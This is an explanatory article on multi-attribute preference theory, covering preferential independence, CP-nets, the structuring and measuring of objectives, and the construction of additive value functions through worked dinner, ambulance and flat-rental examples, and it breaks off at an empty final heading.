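# Specifying preferences over interacting objectives: Keeney and Raiffa's decision analysis, CP-nets and UCP-networks

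## The problem of stating preferences over several objectives

Multi-attribute preference theory deals with choices in which more than one thing matters. A city that picks an airport site cares about cost, noise and travel time. A patient who picks a treatment cares about length of life and about pain. Usually no option is best in every respect, so the chooser has to state how much of one good thing is worth giving up for another, and whether that trade-off depends on the rest of the situation. Decision analysts developed ways to state this in the 1960s and 1970s, and the standard text is the 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. From the 1990s on, computer scientists turned the decision analysts' concepts of independence into graphs that a program can store and search.

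### A dinner with two attributes

*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) uses a dinner as its first example. The diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and the choice of wine depends on the soup: white with fish, red with vegetable.

Soup and wine are the *attributes* here, and each has two levels. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, defines an attribute as a scale for measuring how far an option achieves an objective, such as profit in thousands of dollars. Computer scientists use the word more loosely, for any feature with a set of possible levels, and often write "variable" instead. An *outcome* assigns one level to every attribute, so there are four possible dinners.

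A *preference ranking* orders outcomes from best to worst, with ties allowed. It must be complete, meaning that any two outcomes can be compared, and transitive, meaning that if one dinner is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. The statements above put all four dinners in a single order, even though the diner never looked at all four together. The diner prefers fish soup with white wine to fish soup with red, and fish soup with red to vegetable soup with red, since the wine is the same and the soup is better. The diner also prefers vegetable soup with red to vegetable soup with white.

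Suppose the diner must order the wine before the kitchen staff know which soup they can serve, and the chance of fish soup is 70 percent. Each wine order is then a *lottery*, a probability distribution over outcomes. White wine gives a 70 percent chance of the best dinner and a 30 percent chance of the worst, while red wine gives one of the two middling dinners. Bacchus and Grove (2013) point out in *Graphical models for preference and utility* that the term can mislead because it suggests a randomising device. The probabilities can also express a person's own uncertainty.

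### Why nobody can write out the whole list

A person can easily rank four dinners by hand, but ten attributes with five levels each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 outcomes. Judging one outcome every ten seconds would take about 27,000 hours, or more than thirteen years of full-time work, and an eleventh attribute with five levels would make the job five times as long. Choosing between lotteries requires numerical utilities, and the person must specify almost as many of these as there are outcomes. For N outcomes, Bacchus and Grove count N − 2 independent utilities, because the person can freely set two of them as the zero and the unit of the scale, which leaves 9,765,623 in this example.

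Someone choosing among a handful of options can get by with ranking only those options. In *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, Bouyssou and Pirlot take a consultant through a choice among five offices by asking a few direct questions about which gains would compensate for which losses. But the resulting recommendation applies only to those five offices. If a sixth comes on the market, the questioning has to start again. The consultant also has no model to show a partner or to use to check whether a doubtful answer affects the recommendation.

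Preferences therefore have to be specified through their structure instead of a full list. If the order of one attribute's five levels doesn't depend on the other nine attributes, a single ranking of those levels holds for all 1,953,125 combinations of the others. Most of the theory consists of conditions like this and proofs of what follows from each. In 1975 Keeney divided decision analysis into structuring the problem, quantifying the uncertainties, quantifying the preferences and evaluating the alternatives. He called quantifying the preferences the weakest link for problems with multiple objectives.

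### Value functions and utility functions

A *value function* V gives each outcome a number so that V(a) ≥ V(b) exactly when a is at least as good as b. Such a function exists for any complete and transitive ranking of finitely or countably many outcomes. Bouyssou and Pirlot stress that any increasing transformation of a value function is another value function for the same ranking, so only the order of the numbers is meaningful. A gap of 0.4 between two dinners does not indicate a stronger preference than a gap of 0.1.

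A *utility function* must meet a stricter requirement. It gives each outcome a number so that the expected values of these numbers rank lotteries. The wine order shows the difference. The second column below lists illustrative numbers for the four dinners, and the third lists their squares.

| Dinner | Numbers | Squares |
|---|---|---|
| Fish soup, white wine | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fish soup, red wine | 0.90 | 0.81 |
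| Vegetable soup, red wine | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Vegetable soup, white wine | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both columns rank the dinners in the same order, so they are interchangeable as value functions, but they lead to different choices of wine when used as utility functions. With the first set of numbers, white wine has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70 and red wine has 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, so the diner should order red. With the squares, white still has 0.70 but red drops to 0.642, so the diner should order white. Multiplying every number by 100 and adding 20 would change neither choice. A utility function is fixed except for its scale and zero point, which can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

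The expected-utility theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, justifies using such numbers. In *Expected utility*, Fishburn favours a version with three axioms. The first is that the person's ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive. The second is independence, which requires that if lottery x beats lottery y, then a mixture of x with some third lottery z beats the same mixture of y with z. (This condition concerns mixing probabilities, not independence between attributes.) The third is continuity, which rules out outcomes so good or so bad that nothing could offset even a tiny chance of them. The theorem states that anyone who satisfies the axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function u on outcomes, and that u is unique up to multiplication by a positive constant and addition of any constant. The proof also indicates how to find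 u. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. If the diner is indifferent between fish soup with red wine for certain and a lottery with a 90 percent chance of the best dinner and a 10 percent chance of the worst, then fish soup with red wine has utility 0.9.

People often break the independence axiom. Fishburn cites an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which a majority of 94 respondents did so. Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Preface to First Edition*, call their approach prescriptive. They mean it to help "normally intelligent people who want to think hard and systematically", not to describe how people choose or to set an ideal for a superrational being. On that reading, the experiments do not refute the method, but they do expose a problem with it, because its numbers come from people's answers to questions about lotteries, and those same people often break the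 axiom.

### Preferential independence

Take a set X of attributes and let Y be all the others. X is *preferentially independent* of Y if, for any levels x₁ and x₂ of the attributes in X and any levels y₁ and y₂ of those in Y,

x₁y₁ ≿ x₂y₁ if and only if x₁y₂ ≿ x₂y₂,

where ≿ means "is at least as good as". In words, the ranking of the levels of X is the same wherever the rest stands. When it holds, a person can state that x₁ is better than x₂ *ceteris paribus*, with all other attributes held at the same levels. Everyday preferences mostly have this form. In the CP-nets paper Boutilier and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one. Hansson did not mean that any round table beats any square one, only that it beats a square one of much the same height, wood and price.

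Preferential independence can hold in only one direction. In the dinner example, soup is preferentially independent of wine, because fish soup is better with either wine, but wine is not preferentially independent of soup. Independence can also fail in both directions. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2013), in *UCP-Networks*, give a utility function on two yes-or-no attributes, A and B, with value 9 when both are present, 8 when both are absent, 1 for A alone and 2 for B alone. Having B is better if A is present and worse if A is absent, and the same is true of having A given B, as with two parts that only work as a pair.

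*Conditional preferential independence* covers the case in which a dependence runs through some attributes and not others. Divide the attributes into three sets X, Y and Z. X is conditionally preferentially independent of Y given Z if, for every fixed level z of Z,

x₁y₁z ≿ x₂y₁z if and only if x₁y₂z ≿ x₂y₂z.

Boutilier and colleagues add a main course to the dinner. The diner prefers meat to fish and does not want two fish courses, so fish soup is better before meat and vegetable soup is better before fish. The choice of wine still depends only on the soup, so with fish soup the diner wants white whether meat or fish comes next. Wine is therefore conditionally preferentially independent of the main course given the soup. The diner can state the wine preference in two lines, one for each soup, instead of four.

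Preferential independence of each single attribute is a weaker condition than preferential independence of every group of attributes. Suppose someone scores a holiday as days times quality of weather, plus money left over. More of each is always better, so each attribute on its own is preferentially independent of the other two. But the pair of days and money is not independent of the weather, because an extra day is worth more money when the weather is better. If the weather has quality 1, five days with 4 units of money left scores 9 and seven days with 1 unit left scores 8, so the shorter holiday is preferred. If the weather has quality 3, the scores are 19 and 22, so the longer one is preferred. Keeney defines preferential independence for pairs of attributes so that it implies that the trade-off between two attributes does not depend on the levels of the rest.

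Bouyssou and Pirlot call independence, at least for single attributes, an almost universally accepted hypothesis in their field, but warn that counterexamples are easy to find. For example, someone who prefers pizza to steak may still want steak tomorrow after pizza today, and pizza tomorrow after steak today. Many decision analysts reply that such failures come from badly chosen attributes, and that the analyst should have made variety a separate attribute. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) also takes the traditional view that independence of single attributes holds in most decision problems, but notes that researchers in artificial intelligence want to represent preferences that violate it.

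The reply has some force, but the two meals already determine whether there is variety, so nobody can hold both meals fixed and change the variety. A comparison with all else equal would have to include impossible outcomes, such as pizza twice with plenty of variety. When the attributes are simply the things a person picks, as in a dinner menu or a computer configuration, stating the dependence directly seems more natural.

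### What ceteris paribus rankings leave open

Suppose attributes A and B are preferentially independent of each other, with a₁ better than a₂ and b₁ better than b₂. Then a₁b₁ is the best outcome and a₂b₂ the worst. If a₁b₁ is not available, the choice is between a₁b₂ and a₂b₁, and the two rankings don't determine which is better. For example, a tenant's preference for lower rent and a shorter commute doesn't determine whether they would prefer a cheap flat far from work or an expensive one nearby. The papers on CP-nets and on UCP-networks both make this point and conclude that settling such trade-offs takes stronger conditions.

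The gap grows quickly with more attributes. Suppose each of the ten attributes in the earlier example is preferentially independent of the others and has five strictly ranked levels. The ten rankings are easy to collect, but they settle a comparison only when one outcome is at least as good as the other on every attribute. For two outcomes drawn at random, the chance of this is about 1.2 percent (twice 0.6¹⁰).

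The dinner example did not have this problem. The preferred wine depended on the soup, so the statements ranked all four dinners in one chain. If the diner had preferred white wine with either soup, the statements would not have determined whether fish soup with red was better than vegetable soup with white. A conditional preference can carry information about trade-offs that two unconditional preferences lack.

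### Where the two traditions come from

The mathematics began with the question of how to measure preferences. Physicists can measure length by laying rods end to end, but preferences can't be combined that way. *Conjoint measurement*, which economists and psychologists developed in the early 1960s, instead measures one attribute against another. The economist Gerard Debreu proved in 1960 that if at least three attributes matter, preferences are continuous and every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest, then some value function is a sum of functions of the individual attributes. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 1983), a reprint of that paper, uses a single geometric result, on when three families of curves in a plane can be transformed into three families of parallel lines, to treat this case and two others involving chance. Duncan Luce and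 John Tukey published an algebraic version in 1964.

These results concerned outcomes known for certain. Peter Fishburn extended additivity to lotteries, and in 1967 described utility functions that are sums over overlapping groups of attributes. Raiffa's memorandum for the RAND Corporation, *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives* (1969), set out ways to assess complex options, with examples from medical treatment and from transport in the north-eastern United States. In the same year Keeney finished a doctoral thesis under Raiffa's supervision. The paper drawn from it, *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, introduced utility independence, the lottery counterpart of preferential independence. The 1976 book combined these ideas with practical procedures and case studies. In *Preface to the Cambridge University Press Edition* (1993), Keeney and Raiffa judged that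 the theory of 1976 was still the most relevant for applications. The important addition they named was work on value functions that also express strength of preference.

Computer scientists came to the subject through probability. Bayesian networks, graphs that break a large probability distribution into small local tables, had shown how much independence could shrink a problem. Bacchus and Grove, whose paper first appeared in 1995, asked whether utilities could be broken down in the same way and found the relevance of decision analysts' results to artificial intelligence largely unexplored. The designers of CP-nets, graphs of conditional ceteris paribus preferences, left out numerical utilities because, they argued, ordinary users of a shopping or configuration program often lack the patience, and sometimes the ability, to supply them. UCP-networks added numbers back to these graphs in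 2001, and the full journal paper on CP-nets followed in 2004.

In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, Vassend (2026) observes that the directed graphs in this literature record whatever dependencies a person's preferences have, and proposes that beliefs about cause and effect should constrain those dependencies.

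## Choosing objectives and ways to measure them

The diner in the earlier example knew from the start which attributes mattered, soup and wine, but a city or a firm rarely does. Bell, Keeney and Raiffa (1977), in *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions*, note that analysts have to generate the attributes themselves, that more than one set is usually possible, and that the choice of set depends on how the later analysis will use it. Preferences that look complicated under one set of attributes can be simple under another.

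### From a broad concern to a hierarchy

Keeney and Raiffa start with a concern that is too broad to measure and break it down into more specific objectives. Suppose a city wants a good ambulance service. An analyst asks officials what that means, and they might name patient health, crew safety and cost to taxpayers. Patient health divides further into deaths and lasting disability. The analyst keeps dividing objectives until the lowest ones are measurable, then gives each of those an attribute, such as deaths per year. The result is an *objectives hierarchy*, a tree with the broad concern at the top.

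Since almost any objective can be divided further, Keeney and Raiffa leave out an objective if including it couldn't change which option is best. Raiffa had already described a hierarchical procedure in his 1969 memorandum, but building a good hierarchy still takes a lot of judgement. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues call the hierarchy central to this kind of analysis and note that there is no systematic method for building one.

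Asking why an objective matters leads back up the tree and separates ends from means. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, call an objective *fundamental* if it is an end in itself for the decision at hand, and a *means* objective if it matters only because it helps to achieve something else. For the ambulance service, a fast response is a means to fewer deaths. The same objective can be a means for one person and an end for another, as learning more is for someone who takes a course only to get a pay rise and someone who enjoys the subject. Fundamental objectives are for comparing options, and means objectives help people think of new ones.

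### Natural, constructed and proxy measures

A *natural* attribute is a scale in general use that measures the objective directly, such as dollars for cost. *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (Keeney, 1976) gives the number of fish killed as a possible measure of harm to fish. Where no such scale exists, the analyst can make a *constructed* attribute, such as a scale from 0 to 4 for how badly a power line spoils a view, with a written description of each level. A *proxy* attribute measures something related to the objective rather than the objective itself. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005) offers a model for choosing among the three types and says each attribute should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable.

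Proxies are weakest on directness. Keeney describes a study of nuclear power sites on the New England coast that used four of them, including the number of people living within fifteen miles and the temperature of the water released after cooling. Both are easy to measure, but hardly anyone minds warm water for its own sake. To say how much cooler water is worth, a respondent has to guess how many fish each extra degree would kill. The answer then depends on both that guess and how much the respondent cares about fish, and it goes out of date if biologists revise their estimate of the deaths.

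### Five tests for a set of attributes

Keeney and Raiffa also set five tests for the set of attributes as a whole. It must be *complete*, meaning that it covers every important concern. For the ambulance service, deaths and cost alone would fail this test, because a plan that put crews in danger would look as good as a safe one.

The set of attributes must be *operational*, which means that someone can estimate each option's level on every attribute and that the decision makers understand what the levels mean. A count of deaths over the next hundred years does not meet this requirement, because nobody could estimate it for any of the plans.

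A *decomposable* set of attributes lets people judge a few at a time. Suppose the city lists the chance that its dispatch system breaks down and the number of deaths if it does. Cutting the chance from 10 to 5 percent avoids one expected death if a breakdown would kill twenty people, but only a tenth of a death if it would kill two. Nobody can judge how much the lower chance is worth without knowing how many people a breakdown would kill. Anyone who cares only about the expected number of deaths can replace both attributes with one, expected deaths from breakdowns. Simon and Siebert's *ChatGPT vs. Experts* cites a study of energy decisions in the US Department of Defense that did much the same, merging the likelihood of attacks and disruptions with the size of their effects into one objective, vulnerability.

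A *non-redundant* set counts no concern twice. A set that includes both deaths and response time fails this test if a fast response matters only because it prevents deaths. Finally, the set should be *minimal*, meaning as small as the other tests allow. A set with a separate death count for each of twenty districts would fail if officials cared only about the total.

### Double counting and false interactions

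Redundant attributes can change a decision. Suppose the city scores two ambulance plans on survival and savings from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and weights all attributes equally. The first plan scores 0.8 on survival and 0.3 on savings, an average of 0.55. The second scores 0.4 and 0.8, an average of 0.60, and wins. If the city then adds response time, on which each plan scores the same as on survival, the first plan's average rises to 0.63 and the second's falls to 0.53. The first plan now wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about lives or money.

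Using means as attributes also creates interactions that have little to do with what people want. Suppose heart attacks cause 100 deaths a year in the city. Faster ambulances alone would cut this to 70, defibrillators in public places alone would cut it to 60, and both together would cut it to 55, so faster ambulances save 30 lives without the defibrillators and 5 with them. An official who would spend $1 million to prevent a death would pay $30 million for faster ambulances without the defibrillators and $5 million with them. Preferential independence therefore fails if the attributes are speed, defibrillators and money, because the trade-off between speed and money depends on the defibrillators. Using deaths and money as the attributes removes this interaction, because the official would pay $1 million per death prevented in either case.

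The first list mixes two tasks that Keeney's 1976 paper separates. An *impact model* predicts what each option will cause, and a *preference model* compares the consequences. How defibrillators and ambulances combine is a medical question, so it belongs in the impact model. Reichert, Niederberger and colleagues (2019) likewise suggest that choosing sub-objectives and attributes well can strengthen preferential independence. This gives some support to the decision analysts' view that independence fails because attributes are badly chosen. But better attributes help only when the interaction is a matter of fact rather than preference. If officials also care about fairness between districts, a death in one district may matter more when the others are doing well, and changing the impact model won't remove that dependence.

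### Woodward-Clyde's objectives

Both kinds of problem came up at Woodward-Clyde Consultants, a group of engineering and environmental consultancies with about $25 million in fees in 1973. *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes how the group set out its objectives. In 1972 a planning committee drew up a hierarchy of objectives, taking the top one from the company's statement of purpose, which was about helping employees realise their personal, professional and financial goals. The committee divided this into financial growth and growth in professional capabilities, and ended with twelve attributes. Keeney, as a consultant, then went through the attributes with Keshavan Nair, a vice-president of one of the firms in the group, and by 1974 there were ten.

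| Branch | Attribute and measure in 1972 | What the firm did by 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' investment | Ability to attract investment: shares requested relative to fees | Restated it in dollars, then dropped it |
| Shareholders' investment | Retained earnings: % of fees | Kept it |
| Retirement plan | Contributions: % of fees | Merged it with the next into annual growth of the plan's assets |
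| Retirement plan | Return on the plan's investments: % | Merged it with the one above |
| Pay | Base pay: % annual increase | Kept it, after considering a split into three |
| Pay | Incentive pay: % of fees | Kept it |
| Geographic scope | US coverage: % of promising centres adequately covered | Kept it |
| Geographic scope | Coverage abroad: % of promising centres adequately covered | Changed it to a percentage of US business, in fees |
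| Services | Range of services: disciplines offered as % of those society needs | Kept it |
| Proficiency | Relevant experience: staff-years available as % of those needed | Changed it to % of fees spent on adding experience |
| Proficiency | Formal training: degrees per professional | Kept it, with a narrower range |
| Proficiency | Professional development: % of fees | Took out spending on relevant experience |

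The committee judged the ability to attract investment redundant because retained earnings already covered how desirable it was for senior staff to invest in the firm, and pay covered whether they could afford to. For business abroad, it switched to measuring fees instead of the number of places covered, because fees more directly reflect its main reasons for expanding overseas, which were to soften the effect of an American recession and to take up foreign opportunities.

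Changing one attribute sometimes meant changing another. Once relevant experience was measured as a share of fees, the firm had to exclude the same money from professional development to avoid counting it twice. The new measure also has a weakness, because it records what the firm spends on experience rather than what its staff gain.

Formal training was measured on a constructed scale that counted a bachelor's degree as one, a master's as two and a doctorate as three. In 1972 the committee put the ideal average at 2.25. Keeney and Nair then made a table of the staff mixes that would produce each average. If a quarter of the professionals had only a bachelor's degree, at least half would need a doctorate to reach 2.25. Nair then lowered the ideal to 2.1.

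Base pay was the hardest case. Splitting it into separate attributes for senior principals, for junior principals and associates, and for associate candidates seemed useful, but it violated preferential independence. How much in retained earnings Nair would give up to raise the candidates' pay depended on what the other two groups were getting. If those groups received large raises, it seemed fair to give up more to bring the candidates up to a similar level.

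Keeney and Nair could have kept the three attributes and combined them into a single pay score, because trade-offs among them did not raise this problem. They instead went back to one attribute for base pay, which was simpler, because they thought committee members could keep fairness in mind when using it. The model then left out the interaction, although it remained in people's preferences. For example, if the three groups have equal payrolls, the single attribute has the same value, an average raise of 10 percent, whether everyone gets 10 percent or the two senior groups get 15 percent and the candidates get nothing.

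Incentive pay overlapped a little with base pay, so independence didn't hold exactly there either. After much checking, Keeney and Nair accepted independence as a reasonable approximation. Nair judged that every pair of the final ten attributes was preferentially independent of the rest, and the other committee members gave preliminary agreement.

### The objectives people leave out

Checking a list for overlap doesn't reveal missing objectives. In three studies with business students, Bond and colleagues tested how much people leave out. The students first listed every objective relevant to a decision they had recently made or were about to make. They then ticked the relevant items on a master list of 28 to 31 objectives the researchers had compiled, and matched their own objectives to the ticked ones. The last three columns below show averages per person.

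| Decision | Students analysed | Ticked as relevant | Matched to own list | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Executive MBA programme | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The students missed objectives that they themselves considered important. In the second study, they ranked their ten most important objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Thirty-five percent had missed the objective they ranked first, and 79 percent had missed at least one of their top five. The internship students had a week to think, with a reminder partway through, and still missed about half of their objectives. On a nine-point scale, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 in importance on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed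 themselves. They rated an irrelevant objective that the researchers had added only 2.9, so they weren't rating everything highly.

These numbers probably overstate how many *ends* people miss. Bond and colleagues chose not to separate means from ends, and their internship list included items such as enhancing a CV and making networking contacts, which many students would want only to help them get a later job. They also acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions.

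The same pattern appeared among business executives. In the 1990s Keeney interviewed twelve of them for about an hour each about the goals of a new software company that the disk-drive maker Seagate was putting together. He combined their answers into 39 specific objectives, which the group agreed represented what the company wanted. The executives had named an average of 14 of these, or 36 percent, and only one had named more than half.

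Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, tested several ways to help people list more of their objectives. In the largest experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship and then had a second try. Those who were simply asked to review their lists added 0.55 on average. Those warned that people usually miss more than half of their important objectives added 2.8. Those given the same warning and asked for at least three, six or nine more added 3.1, 3.9 and 4.9 respectively. The added objectives were about as important to the students as the original ones. The researchers suggest asking people to roughly double their first list.

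A longer list of objectives isn't always more complete. In another experiment, with 158 students, those given category headings such as "personal costs" wrote down 12.7 objectives on average, against 9.2 for those without help, but both groups then recognised 7.9 objectives on the master list that they had missed. Students who saw four sample objectives did worse, missing 10.8, perhaps because the samples narrowed their thinking.

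*Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning* (Haag, Zürcher and Lienert, 2019) found a similar shortfall in a field study of 71 stakeholders in five Swiss decisions about wastewater systems. Unaided, participants named 3.3 objectives on average. Category headings and an exercise in taking other people's perspectives made no substantial difference, but a master list raised the average to 12. In each case, five to nine participants were enough to produce all 30 to 38 distinct objectives, so asking several people separately is a practical way to build a master list.

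Language models can also suggest objectives. Simon and Siebert asked GPT-4o Mini, a small model long since surpassed by newer ones, for objectives in six organisational and policy decisions that decision analysts had already studied. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median scores were 6.25 for understandability and 5 for measurability, but 3 for non-redundancy and 2.75 for both completeness and decomposability. Many of the objectives were means, even when the prompt asked only for fundamental objectives. For two of the decisions, Simon and Siebert added advice on how to come up with objectives and an expert's critique of the first attempt. The model then cut each list to six objectives, and decomposability rose from 1.5 to 4.5 for one decision and from 3 to 4.5 for the other.

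## Building a value function when outcomes are certain

Once a person has chosen a set of attributes, the next step is to find out how they would trade one against another. When outcomes are known in advance, Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, ask how much of one objective the person would give up for a fixed improvement in another.

### Indifference curves

Take a tenant who cares about a flat's monthly rent, its floor area and the commute to work. For a flat of 50 square metres, the tenant finds these five combinations equally good:

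| Commute (minutes) | 60 | 51 | 40 | 27 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent ($ a month) | 1,000 | 1,120 | 1,240 | 1,360 | 1,480 |

A line through these points is an *indifference curve*, which joins outcomes that a person ranks equally. Its slope is the *rate of substitution*, here the extra rent the tenant would pay for each minute saved. The rate is about $13 a minute when the commute is close to an hour and about $7 a minute when it is between 10 and 27 minutes.

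A full set of such curves would rank every combination of rent and commute at 50 square metres. But if the curves changed shape with floor area, the tenant would have to draw a new set for every size of flat.

### When values can be added

An *additive value function* gives each attribute its own curve and adds up the results:

v(x₁, …, xₙ) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ).

Each vᵢ runs from 0 at the attribute's worst level to 1 at its best, and the scaling constants λᵢ, or weights, are positive and sum to 1. If a person's ranking of outcomes is complete, transitive and continuous, and at least three attributes affect it, then an additive value function exists exactly when every subset of the attributes is preferentially independent of the rest.

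One direction of this theorem is simple. If values add, the terms for any attributes on which two outcomes agree cancel, so the levels of those attributes can't affect the comparison. The other direction, which Debreu proved in 1960, is more surprising because independence concerns only rankings, yet it implies that values add. Continuity means that a small enough change to an outcome never reverses a strict preference. A tenant who always chose the shorter commute, however small the difference, and considered rent only to break ties would violate it.

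The theorem also determines the shape of each curve. Two additive value functions for the same ranking, unlike value functions in general, can differ only in their unit and zero points. Bouyssou and Pirlot use this to answer the complaint that adding is an arbitrary simplification, because the analyst chooses the curves so that the sum of their values represents the ranking.

The theorem assumes that the person can rank every combination of levels, including ones that nobody offers. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, give the example of a car with one maker's badge but another's engine and price. They think the assumption is usually acceptable, since people can imagine things that don't exist. Versions of the theorem that cover only some combinations need conditions that are harder to test and often have no interpretation in terms of preferences.

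### Why two attributes need a further condition

With only two attributes, X and Y, preferential independence does not guarantee an additive value function. It requires the ranking of each attribute's levels to stay the same when the other attribute changes, but there is no third attribute across which it could require the trade-off between X and Y to stay the same. An additive function therefore also needs *corresponding trade-offs*. If two steps in Y are each worth the same step in X from one starting level of X, they must also be worth the same as each other from any other starting level of X.

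The score x + y + x²y fails this condition. It gives the following values:

| | y = 0 | y = 1 | y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| x = 3 | 3 | 13 | 33 |

Scores increase along every row and column, so each attribute is preferentially independent of the other. Starting from (x, y) = (0, 0), raising y to 1 is worth as much as raising x to 1, because both give a score of 1. Starting from (0, 1), raising y to 3 is also worth as much as raising x to 1, because both give 3. An additive function would therefore have to value the two steps in y equally at every x. But when x = 1, raising y from 0 to 1 is worth as much as raising x from 1 to 3, while raising y from 1 to 3 is worth less (7 against 13), so no additive function can reproduce this ranking.

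A third attribute rules such cases out. Suppose money also matters and every pair of attributes is preferentially independent of the third. If two steps in y are worth the same step in x, they have the same price in money. The trade-off between y and money doesn't depend on x, so the two prices stay equal at every level of x, and the two steps in y are always worth the same step in x. Mathematicians often replace corresponding trade-offs with the *Thomsen condition*, in which two indifferences imply a third. Abdellaoui and Gonzales likewise need it only when there are two attributes.

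These results also rely on attributes that vary finely enough for exact matches to exist. When an attribute has only a few levels, such as the number of bedrooms, there may be no indifferences to test. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a ranking of nine outcomes, with three levels on each of two attributes, that satisfies independence and contains no ties but still has no additive form. If a, b and c are the levels of the first attribute and d, e and f those of the second, the order from best to worst is ad, bd, ae, af, be, cd, ce, bf, cf. Since af ranks above cd, an additive form would have to make a and f together worth more than c and d. But bd ranks above ae and ce ranks above bf, and adding the inequalities for these two comparisons gives the opposite. With few levels, an analyst can write each answer as a linear inequality and use a linear program to check whether any additive function satisfies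 them all.

### From questions to curves

The tenant is considering three flats:

| Flat | Rent | Commute | Floor area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb | $900 | 51 minutes | 38 m² |
| Riverside | $1,200 | 27 minutes | 66 m² |
| Centre | $1,400 | 10 minutes | 50 m² |

The analyst sets ranges that cover all three: rent from $1,600 down to $800, commute from 60 minutes down to 10, and floor area from 30 to 90 square metres.

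The analyst first tests independence by repeating a trade-off question about two attributes while changing the level of the third. Suppose the tenant would pay $240 more than a rent of $1,000 to cut the commute from 60 minutes to 40 in a flat of 38 square metres. The analyst asks the same question for a flat of 66 square metres, then compares the two floor areas again at other rents and commutes. If the answers don't depend on the floor area, the pair of rent and commute is preferentially independent of it. The analyst then tests rent and floor area in the same way, at several commutes.

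Running this test on every subset would be impractical, because ten attributes have 1,022 subsets, excluding the empty set and the full set. When the attributes vary finely enough, it is sufficient to test the pairs that combine one chosen attribute with each of the others. That takes nine tests for ten attributes and two for the tenant's three.

The next step, *midvalue splitting*, finds the curve for each attribute. The *midvalue* of a range is the level that divides it into two improvements for which the person would give up the same amount of some other attribute, starting from the same level of that other attribute each time. At a rent of $1,000, the tenant would pay at most $240 more to cut the commute from 60 minutes to 40, and the same to cut it from 40 to 10. So 40 minutes is the midvalue and gets a value of 0.5. Splitting each half the same way gives values of 0.25 at 51 minutes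 and 0.75 at 27. The same questions about floor area give values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 at 38, 50 and 66 square metres.

The analyst measures changes in rent against a different attribute, commute time. The tenant would accept a commute of 54 minutes instead of 10 to cut the rent from $1,600 to $1,200, and would accept the same change to cut it from $1,200 to $800. The midvalue is therefore $1,200, and further splits show that the curve for rent is a straight line. *Preference Conditions for Multiattribute Value Functions* sets out tests of a person's preferences. If the preferences pass, the value function must have a simple formula, which makes it easier to assess.

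*Standard sequences* are another way to find a curve. The analyst fixes a step in one attribute and asks for a series of steps in another that are each worth the same as it. If the same step in commuting time is worth an increase in nearby clients from 70 to 78 percent and also one from 78 to 88 percent, those two increases are equal in value. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that analysts seldom use the method, partly because an error in the first match carries over to all later ones.

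The last step is to set the weights. The tenant considers a flat that is worst on everything, with a rent of $1,600, a 60-minute commute and 30 square metres of floor area. The tenant says that cutting the commute to 10 minutes would be as good as taking $480 off the rent, and that enlarging the flat to 90 square metres would be as good as taking off $320. The full range of rent is $800, so the commute's weight is 480/800 = 0.6 times the weight of rent, and floor area's weight is 320/800 = 0.4 times the weight of rent. The three weights must sum to 1, so they are 0.5 for rent, 0.3 for the commute and 0.2 for floor area.

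The analyst could also ask about *swings*, which are changes in one attribute from its worst level to its best. The tenant gives 100 points to the swing they want most and rates the others against it. If the commute gets 60 points and floor area gets 40, the weights are the same as before.

| Flat | Rent × 0.5 | Commute × 0.3 | Floor area × 0.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside | 0.500 × 0.5 | 0.75 × 0.3 | 0.75 × 0.2 | 0.625 |
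| Suburb | 0.875 × 0.5 | 0.25 × 0.3 | 0.25 × 0.2 | 0.563 |
| Centre | 0.250 × 0.5 | 1.00 × 0.3 | 0.50 × 0.2 | 0.525 |

Riverside ranks first. Each $100 of rent is worth 0.0625, exactly Riverside's lead over Suburb (0.5625 before rounding), so the tenant should choose Riverside unless its rent rises by more than $100.

### A weight means nothing without its range

The weight of 0.5 reflects the value of going from $1,600 to $800 in rent, compared with the other two swings. It doesn't mean that rent is half of what matters to the tenant. Suppose the tenant notices that the flats on offer only cost between $900 and $1,400 and rescales rent so that $1,400 scores 0 and $900 scores 1. The rent swing is now worth $500 instead of $800, so the correct weights become 500/1,300, 480/1,300 and 320/1,300, or about 0.38, 0.37 and 0.25, and Riverside still wins.

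If the tenant rescales rent but keeps the old weights, every dollar counts 1.6 times as much as before. Suburb then scores 0.625 and Riverside 0.575, so the tenant chooses the wrong flat even though their preferences haven't changed.

For the same reason, Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a common but critical mistake to set weights by asking which attribute is more important. The question makes no sense until someone says how much of each attribute is at stake.

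### Smith and Dyer's argument

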